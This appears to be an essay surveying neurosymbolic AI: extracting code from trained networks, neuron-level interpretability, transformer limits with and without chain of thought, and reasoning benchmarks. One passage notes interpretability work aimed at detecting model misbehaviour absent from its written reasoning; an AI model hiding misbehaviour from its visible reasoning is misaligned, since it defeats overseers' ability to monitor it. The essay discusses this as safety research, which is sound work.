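The code may not include the reason for each rule. When Kumar and colleagues scrambled the names, the language model wrote worse rules from the same numbers, so it had relied partly on knowledge in its weights. A finished rule about income doesn't contain the reason education should matter, just as MYCIN's rules didn't include the fact that patients can die. Whoever repairs the rule has to supply that knowledge again. Such a system runs on its own between repairs, but over several years it depends on a network almost as much as a network plus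 checker does.

Researchers could measure this dependence by giving the code, tests and notes to a different language model and to a team of people, and asking each to make the same changes. If the new maintainers did nearly as well as the original agent, most of the necessary knowledge would be in the files. If only large language models could make the changes, and they did much worse after the researchers scrambled the names in the code, the system would still rely on knowledge that nobody had written down.

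## Reading algorithms out of trained networks

A coding agent that writes rules from data has to find an algorithm that works. A trained neural network that does the task already contains one, but it is encoded in weights that are hard to read. If researchers could translate that algorithm into code, they would have a program that runs without the network.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed building powerful AI this way so that people could control it. Their plan amounts to five steps:

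1. Train a neural network on a task, so that it discovers an algorithm.
2. Extract the algorithm as ordinary code.
3. Write a formal specification for the code. People stay in charge of this, with help from AI.
4. Have an AI prove that the code meets the specification, and check the proof with software that no AI wrote.
5. Run the code instead of the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that a neural network is useful for learning an algorithm but not for running it afterward. A slight change to a weight changes the network's error slightly, so training software can calculate which way to adjust billions of weights at once. But changing one character of a Python program often breaks it, so a search through programs has to try an enormous number of possibilities separately. The network's advantage ends when training does, and they expected verified code to then do the same job equally well.

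That assumes the algorithm fits into a reasonably compact program. An algorithm for adding numbers does, but the shortest accurate program for recognising a face might be little more than the network's own arithmetic copied into Python. Proving anything about that copy would be as hard as proving it about the network.

The first of two ways to extract an algorithm is to have the network turn its own knowledge into code, much as physicists turn their intuition about falling objects into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worried about this approach because humans are the only species that does this fairly well. An AI might therefore need to reach human level before it could turn everything it knows into code, and some researchers think that would be too late for safety.

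AI systems are far more capable now than in 2023, but they can't necessarily describe how they work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The alternative is to give another AI full access to the network's weights and activity and have it work out the algorithm. This is an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The worry about human-level AI is weaker here because the second AI only needs to be good at analysing networks.

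### Extracting a program that adds

Tegmark helped test the idea on small networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, software that automatically turns a trained network into a Python program.

One of their networks learned to add binary numbers. It reads one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the answer after each pair. Its only memory is a short list of numbers called the hidden state:

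```
new hidden state = f(old hidden state, next pair of digits)
output digit     = g(new hidden state)
```

Here f and g are small neural networks. To replace them with code, MIPS has to find the variables, then the operations.

**Finding the variables.** MIPS records the hidden state at every step of many examples. In this case, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which could represent the four combinations of two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways to label the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The two bits turn out to be the output digit and the carry.

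**Finding the operations.** MIPS can now write f as a table of bits and look for the shortest formula that fits it. The order of the carry and the two input digits doesn't matter, so the table can use their total:

| Total | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

**Writing the program.** MIPS puts the formulas into a loop, which is equivalent to this:

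```
carry := 0
for each pair of digits c, d, from right to left:
    total := carry + c + d
    output 1 if total is odd, otherwise 0
    carry := 1 if total is more than 1, otherwise 0
```

To add 3 and 1, the program reads them in binary as 011 and 001. From right to left, the totals including carries are 2, 2 and 1, so it outputs 0, 0 and 1, which gives 100, or 4. Children learn this carrying method at school, but nobody programmed it into the network or MIPS.

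Other networks store whole numbers. Suppose part of the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 0.2 + 1.5k, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and use k as the variable.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an extracted program reproduces the network's behaviour. The simplest measure is

```
fidelity = inputs on which program and network agree / inputs tested
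```

using inputs that played no part in training or extraction. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, wants researchers to report it for any symbolic description they extract.

For two 10-digit binary numbers there are about a million possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. For two 20-digit numbers there are about a trillion, so testing a random sample is more practical, but a sample can miss rare disagreements. If a program and a network agree on all of 65,536 random inputs, they could still disagree on up to about one input in 22,000 (at 95% confidence).

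A program extracted from a network can be more accurate than the network but have imperfect fidelity to it. For example, if a network adds correctly except when it has to carry through 15 digits in a row, a perfect adder wouldn't reproduce that mistake. This is an improvement under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because the program replaces the network. But if the network stays in use, a proof about the program doesn't cover the inputs on which the two differ.

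Michaud and colleagues tested the extracted binary adder program and also used Dafny to prove that it correctly adds any binary numbers, though they had to do part of this work by hand. This is a complete but very small example of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

### What MIPS recovered

MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks (52%). Each task turned one or two lists of numbers into a new list. The team included only tasks that a network had already learned perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. Successes included running totals and simple physics, such as an object moving under gravity. Apart from binary, MIPS failed at addition in every base the team tried (3 to 7), although people use the same carrying method in all of them.

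Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the hidden states were too noisy for MIPS to recover an exact table. A person could sometimes still see the right formula, but a few wrong entries were enough to make the software fail. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, whereas MIPS assumes a limited number of distinct states. This happened when the task was to find the most common number so far.

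GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code from examples instead of reading a network, solved 30 of the same tasks. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. That was a good result in January 2024, but language models have since become much better at writing code, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. MIPS is still interesting because it doesn't depend on people having written similar programs before.

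Scaling up the method is difficult. The largest network in the study had a hidden state of 81 numbers, and 16 tasks needed only one number. Trying every labelling also quickly becomes impractical, because three bits have 40,320 possible labellings and four have about 21 trillion.

Michaud and colleagues listed transformers, the type of network behind language models, as future work. The 2026 studies of language models described below address the earlier question of whether such large networks divide into parts that people can understand. None of these studies produces a program that could replace the model.

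### Whether large networks have readable parts

A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from its inputs. In a language model, the neuron then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the activation, to the model's internal state.

For years, most researchers thought that studying individual neurons was a poor way to understand a network. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained extra networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

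In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had mostly been a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

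Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata thinks many neurons grow this way during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

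A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested a different Qwen model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

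*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

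Groups of neurons can be readable too. A circuit is a set of parts that work together to produce some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. When the model was given a city and asked for the capital of its state, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer.

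These studies used different methods and mostly different models, and together they are strong evidence that neurons are much easier to read than researchers believed in 2023. They are weaker evidence for Cammarata's figure of 90%, because they measured other things.

### From a readable part to a program

Knowing what a neuron represents is like knowing which cluster in the adding network represents the carry. This knowledge identifies a variable, but someone still has to find the rule that updates it and connect that rule to the rest of the program. Anthropic (2025) similarly described its approach to interpretability as first finding the meaningful parts, then working out how they interact.

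A program for the "John" neuron would need to specify exactly when the neuron activates, how strongly, and what later parts of the network do with the result. A description such as "adds John in contexts about Gospel authors" is too vague to run. When Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off. That is impressive for short English descriptions, but it is not accurate enough for a program such as an adder, which would be useless if it got 27% of its carries wrong.

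A circuit that controls a behaviour may also be far from a complete program for it. The rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb can be written in one line, but finding the subject of an arbitrary sentence is much harder, and the 100 neurons may depend on thousands of other parts of the network to do it. It is not always clear where a circuit begins and ends, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what circuits are.

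A direct test would be to find the parts of a language model that add numbers and replace them with an extracted program. If the model then gave the same answers on unseen sums, including when it used the result in a longer problem, the extraction would have worked. If its answers changed, the program would be missing something the network used. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a simpler benchmark, in which some researchers train networks on known algorithms such as Quicksort and others try to recover the algorithms from the weights.

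### The case against extraction

d'Avila Garcez supports combining neural and symbolic AI, but calls extraction "the main bottleneck". He considers it a daunting task, perhaps an impossible one, for networks as large as language models. He would instead extract rules from small parts of a network during training, reason about them, put what was learned back into the network, and repeat.

His example is a network that learns to compare the heights of toy towers. If it yields a rule like the one for rivers, with "is greater than" in place of "drains into", that rule applies however many towers there are, and it applies to numbers too. He argues, correctly, that exact rules also stop the small rounding errors that build up inside networks. But exactness doesn't help if the extracted rule is wrong.

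The size of a full description is another problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Those 286,000 are 21.5% of the largest model's neurons, so it has about 1.3 million. Describing each in 20 words would take about 27 million words, roughly a year of full-time reading. But a program also needs the connections. If just 50 connections per neuron needed a sentence each, reading those sentences would take about another 50 years. AI systems could read all of it, and a person who wanted to understand one decision would need only a small part. But a program that replaced the whole network would have to include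 everything the network needs.

Some of the network also remains unexplained, and the average error doesn't show how much this matters. If a model behaves dangerously once in a million tokens, a description that omits this behaviour will still have a very low average error. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally hoped interpretability would help them anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A description's accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence of its accuracy in those situations.

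An explanation can also look convincing when the network hasn't learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares the field with a brain-scanning study that seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. Researchers can guard against this mistake by running the same method on a random network. MIPS is less exposed to the problem because researchers can check whether its program gives the right answers.

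Experts disagree widely about how much progress the neuron findings represent. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little about how they work together.

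Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. One of the leading groups is therefore putting less effort into complete extraction. Urgency explains much of this change, so it isn't evidence that complete extraction is impossible.

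Readable neurons can be useful even without extracting a complete program from the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, though usually less accurately than classifiers trained for the purpose.

### Are symbolic systems easier to understand?

Extracting code from a network would be less valuable if the code were as hard to understand as the network. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) argued that logic and probability models are not inherently easier to understand than neural networks. Its example is a small model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

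This model looks easy to understand largely because of the names of its variables. If we rename them, X1 affects X2 and X3, either of which can cause X4, which causes X5. As with the rivers, the calculation still works, but a reader can no longer tell that it is about a pavement. The names might also be wrong, since a variable called "rain" could be tracking cloud cover. If a computer learned the model from data, the variables would have no names, just like a network's neurons.

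In *Opening the AI black box*, for example, one network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. After simplification, MIPS extracted a program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without simplification, it produced an equivalent program full of lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. Both programs are explicit Python, but almost nobody could tell what the longer one does by reading it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common assumption that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

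People who replied to Wentworth mostly accepted that unnamed symbols are hard to read, but thought he had overstated the problem. They argued that a symbolic model with 1,000 unnamed variables should be much easier to study than a network that needs a million neurons to do the same thing, and that people who write a model by hand can usually find and correct a misleading name. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison has to use symbolic models that a computer has learned, because nobody can write by hand a model that does everything a large network does, and Cyc's history supports him on this last point.

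Another reply is that designers can choose meaningful building blocks in advance. A program that recognises handwriting by combining pen strokes will be easier to follow than one that combines arbitrary numbers, even if a computer writes both. CLIPPER's rules are readable partly because they use named columns such as education. Sceptics answer that any model simple enough to read this way will be too simple for general intelligence. That objection has not been settled, because nobody has built a readable general reasoner.

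Some people make a similar argument about safety. Engineers usually get secure software by restricting how they build it, rather than by building it freely and trying to prove it secure afterwards. Extraction takes the second approach, and even short programs can be very hard to reason about. For example, the Collatz rule takes only a few lines of code, but mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that it always leads to 1 and have not succeeded.

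Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends more on whether a machine can prove things about the code than on whether people can read it. The Dafny proof about the binary adder would still work if someone renamed the carry X7. People do have to know what the inputs and outputs represent, though, to write the specification. For an adder they are just numbers, but a program that controls a power grid would also need a world model.

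## Deciding whether an explicit symbolic part is needed

Translating textbooks, writing rules and extracting code from networks all take work. Someone who only wants a capable reasoner could skip that work if a network can reason reliably on its own, so a pathway can fail to produce a symbolic reasoner even if every step in it is possible.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 5. It is easy to track the ball by following the swaps one at a time. It moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1.

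A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates all the tokens in parallel, using information from other tokens. A model with 100 layers therefore has 100 stages of computation to produce the next token, whether its input lists ten swaps or ten thousand.

Researchers make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main theorems. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and the number of bits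 it uses for each number grows no faster than log n. If that number of bits is fixed, the transformer is weaker still and can't even tell whether more than half the digits are 1s in lists of every length.

The cup problem is an example of state tracking, which means working out the state of something after a series of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that the general version is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Complexity theorists generally assume, but haven't proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no single transformer can follow the cups through lists of every length in one pass. A large enough transformer could still handle every list up to a chosen length.

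### What written steps add

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. For the cups, a model can write the ball's position after each swap: 2, 5, 5, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so the model can compute it in one pass.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of intermediate steps it can write.

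| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (about log n bits) |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the last two rows rely on a slightly idealised transformer. Each token attends equally to all the best-matching earlier tokens and can't attend to itself, and the network can rescale selected parts of its internal state separately.

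In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol the machine should read next, the transformer adds up all the moves to get the current position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

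*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved a related result for numbers with a fixed number of bits. It also tested transformers on combining several reorderings of five objects, a task much like the cups. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

A model can also add steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run their input through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word.

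So theory gives no reason to think a network needs a separate solver for problems in P. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the theorems don't cover a network that occasionally makes mistakes. Each written step also takes a full pass through the network, so recording one swap can take billions of arithmetic operations. Merrill and Sabharwal think the number of passes in the table's last row would probably be impractical for a large transformer.

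### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

A network that gets the right answers might be following rules or only behaving as if it were, so researchers have examined the internal workings of such networks. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how the open model Llama3-70B completes patterns such as "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map ...". The answer is "sun", because the third word in each group repeats the first. In other prompts it repeats the second. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

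Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which tokens to draw information from. The first group converts each word into a role, such as "same as the first word". The second predicts which role comes next, and the third finds the word that has this role in the current example. This resembles how a program uses a variable and then looks up its value.

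To test whether the first group represented roles, they compared prompts containing "cat dog cat" with prompts containing "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the word has a different role in each. They copied a head's activity at that word from the second kind of prompt into the first. If the head represented only the word "cat", copying its activity should make no difference. For some heads, copying instead shifted the model's preference from "sun" towards "map", the answer under the other rule.

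They then switched off the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to do as much damage. This is strong evidence that the model uses the first group of heads for the task. The roles weren't perfectly abstract, though, because those heads also kept some information about the particular words.

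Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. They calculated the network's average activity at the third word under each rule, e_A and e_B, and then altered its activity z on a new prompt:

```
z  →  z − e_A + e_B
```

The flip rate is how often this makes the network give the answer for the other rule. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 words to 95%. The design of the network mattered much less. Even multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, reached 100%.

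This weakens Marcus's argument from his own perceptron, which learned to copy even binary numbers and then failed on odd ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000, Li and Webb's perceptrons could handle a word in one role after training on it only in the other. Marcus's test was harder, because none of his training examples had a 1 in the last place. But those examples were also very uniform, and Li and Webb's networks failed to develop roles when their training examples were like that.

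These results show that networks can learn something like variables without anyone building them in. Learning them doesn't make a network a symbolic reasoner, because the rule for combining the roles is in the weights, where nobody can read or edit it as a statement. The patterns are also very simple, and Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama.

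### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known evidence that language models reason unreliably comes from school maths. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and gave them to 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 percentage points for one model and about 15 for another.

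In a further test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a question about the cost of some pencils might mention that three of them are blue. Scores fell by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The variation between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 50 such sets will typically beat the worst by about 18 points by chance alone. The gap will be smaller if some questions are always easy, but a gap of 12 or 15 points would still not be surprising.

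*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the open models, using statistics that account for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers similar. When Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on those 8 models, 5 showed no significant change with any of them.

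A drop that isn't significant can still be real, and 100 original questions is a small sample. Długosz and colleagues also didn't repeat the strongest part of the 2024 study, the test with irrelevant clauses. But all of those models are now old. In the 2026 experiments by Qi and colleagues, an ordinary agent solved nearly all the school maths problems even though the numbers varied, and language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Current models can do genuine mathematical reasoning, whether or not the 2024 models could.

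### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

Researchers at Apple gave the puzzle to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models did well with few disks but began to fail badly at seven or eight. Eight disks take 255 moves, and they typically made their first mistake around move 40. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models also wrote much less on puzzles they couldn't solve.

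*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, because each move is easy to work out. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several of the same models very reliably wrote a correct one. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses a widely shared critique of the Apple paper as AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. The experiment could still be sound even if the critique was a joke, and anyone can check such a program by running it. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is better evidence of memory than of planning.

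Even a low error rate per move can make accuracy collapse as the puzzle grows. A model that makes one mistake in 40 moves on average will finish a five-disk puzzle 46% of the time, a seven-disk puzzle 4% of the time, and an eight-disk puzzle less than 0.2% of the time. The real models did better than this on small puzzles, so their error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew. To have a 99% chance of writing out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks correctly, a model could average only about one mistake in 3.3 million moves. An ordinary computer running the program easily achieves this.

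Current models still have this weakness on long enough problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gave models long lists of changes to variables and asked for the final values, which a few lines of code would get right every time. In the easier lists, each line sets a variable to a given number. In the harder ones, a line might add to the old value or swap two variables, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the easier lists, but on the harder ones they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

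The same study trained small networks on these lists. Transformers couldn't fully learn the swapping problems even at the lengths they trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a network that carries a memory forward from one token to the next, learned them perfectly at those lengths, though it eventually failed on longer ones. A better kind of network might therefore reduce the need for an explicit symbolic part.

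### A robot with and without a planner

Marcus considers a robot experiment the best recent support for the Apple paper. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. One set-up used π0, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). A second, neurosymbolic set-up used a symbolic planner to choose the moves, a network to locate the blocks, and separately trained networks to carry out each move. In a third, a version of π0 received the correct plan one instruction at a time.

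| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

The three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed 0.87^7, or 38%, of the time. If each succeeds 99% of the time, all seven succeed 93% of the time. The actual results were 34% and 95%, so more reliable movement could explain almost all of the gap between them. The match is partly luck, because π0's failures clustered near the start of the game. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to poor movement, and the version with a correct plan never finished a game.

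The four-block result is slightly better evidence about planning. Without a plan, π0 began by repeating the opening from the three-block game, which is wrong for four blocks, but it also failed when given the right instructions.

The systems also had different training. π0 was trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. The neurosymbolic system inferred the rules from only 50 examples of stacking, but people had labelled how each example changed the arrangement of blocks.

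A fairer test would keep the same camera system and controllers and change only the planner. Duggan and colleagues found that GPT-5, when shown pictures of the start and the goal, wrote an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one otherwise. If the neurosymbolic system had used those plans, it might have finished roughly 0.84 × 95%, or 80%, of the three-block games. By this estimate, the symbolic planner accounts for about 15 points of the 61-point gap between the two systems. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the symbolic planner might add less to a current model.

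Other experiments provide stronger evidence that explicit planning helps. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model extracts the relevant facts about a simulated home from images, and a planner then searches for a sequence of actions. This approach succeeded on 90 to 99% of household tasks, and small models with the planner beat much larger ones without it. The planner also uses an explicit description of what each action does, which may explain part of the advantage. *NS-VLA* (2026) broke instructions into a sequence of basic steps and tracked which one the robot was on. It succeeded in 60% of 100 trials on a real robot arm, compared with 40% for a system without this structure.

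The best counterexample is *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve a vision-language-action model whose only inputs were text and images. On the long tasks in LIBERO, a standard task set, the model's success rate rose from 17.3% to 97.6%. Nobody ran a symbolic planner alongside it for comparison, but a planner could add at most 2.4 points on these tasks. The model needed better training, though its initial 17.3% would have looked like good evidence that such models can't handle long tasks.

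The explicit part can be a record rather than a planner. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robot completed the Tower of Hanoi in several trials while neural models reasoned over a scene graph, an explicit record of the objects and how they relate. The record may have helped for the same reason that writing down the ball's position helps with the cups.

### Which part of a coding agent does the reasoning?

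In his post on Claude Code, Marcus wrote, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He counts any call to a code interpreter as using symbolic AI for an important part of the work.

Sutton's objection to hand-crafted symbolic parts hardly applies to a coding agent, because the model writes the program itself. LeCun's view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning is a more direct challenge. One reason to agree with him is that training adjusts weights by tiny amounts, while an exact rule usually can't change by a tiny amount. But reinforcement learning requires only a score for the result, so a network can learn to use a solver without adjusting the solver, as coding agents and AlphaProof show.

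The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American's reporter that the whole argument is a distraction: "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

Marcus is right that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, but so are a chatbot with a calculator and the chess program Stockfish, which combines a neural network with a tree of possible moves. We can't tell from the label which part of a system its performance comes from.

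Suppose someone asks a coding agent to list the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The network recognises the puzzle, chooses a method and writes a short program, which the interpreter executes exactly to produce 32,767 correct moves. If the program contains a mistake, the interpreter may report an error, but the network has to work out what caused it. Most of what people would call reasoning here happens in the network, although the answer would probably be wrong without the interpreter.

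Experiments in which researchers changed one part at a time suggest that Marcus is right that explicit tools help, but wrong to rule out scaling as a cause. On the VeriSoftBench proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in one coding program than in another, so the surrounding software mattered a lot. But on the Erdős problems, DeepMind's basic agent failed when it ran on smaller language models, even though it could still use Lean. The top scores on ARC-AGI-3 apparently came from models that ran no code.

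A direct test of his claim would compare an older and a newer model, each with and without the ability to run code, on the same tasks and budget. If the newer model without code beat the older one with it, more of the progress would have come from the network than from the tools.

### When a solver or checker earns its cost

A solver replaces errors in reasoning with errors in translation. Suppose a network translates a problem correctly with probability t, after which the solver always gets the right answer. If the network instead works through n steps itself, getting each right with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^n. The solver is more accurate when

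```
t > p^n,   or equivalently   n > log t / log p
```

If t is 0.95, the solver does better on problems longer than about 5 steps when p is 0.99, 51 steps when p is 0.999, and 513 steps when p is 0.9999. As networks become more reliable, solvers are worth using only on longer problems, unless translation improves too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly proposes a practical threshold beyond which a model should hand its reasoning to a tool, and relates that threshold to the network's architecture.

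This favours a solver for rotas, long calculations and the cup problem, where the rules are short and exact but applying them takes many steps, and the network for judging whether an email is rude, where t is low because nobody can state the rules.

A checker is worth paying for if the mistakes it catches would cost more than the checking. If a network is wrong 2% of the time and the checker catches 90% of those mistakes, it catches 18 per 1,000 answers. If checking costs 10 cents an answer, catching each mistake costs about $5.56. That is worth paying when checking bridge designs, but not film recommendations. False alarms add to the cost, as does the time people spend writing specifications if each task needs a new one.

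An explicit part can also reduce energy use when the network is already accurate. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses classical planning to avoid running a robot's large network at some steps. In successful trials on real robots, this cut energy use by an average of 52.4% with one network and 29.1% with another. An explicit part can also reduce the amount of training data needed. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about how objects in a scene relate with 99% accuracy. With a symbolic part, 10% of that number was enough, and even 1% gave 92% accuracy.

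These savings shrink if the rules change often and someone has to keep rewriting them. They can also disappear when a better network comes out, so it makes sense to switch the explicit part off after each upgrade and measure how accuracy and cost change. If they barely change, the only reason to keep the explicit part is that someone needs a proof or a readable record of the decision.
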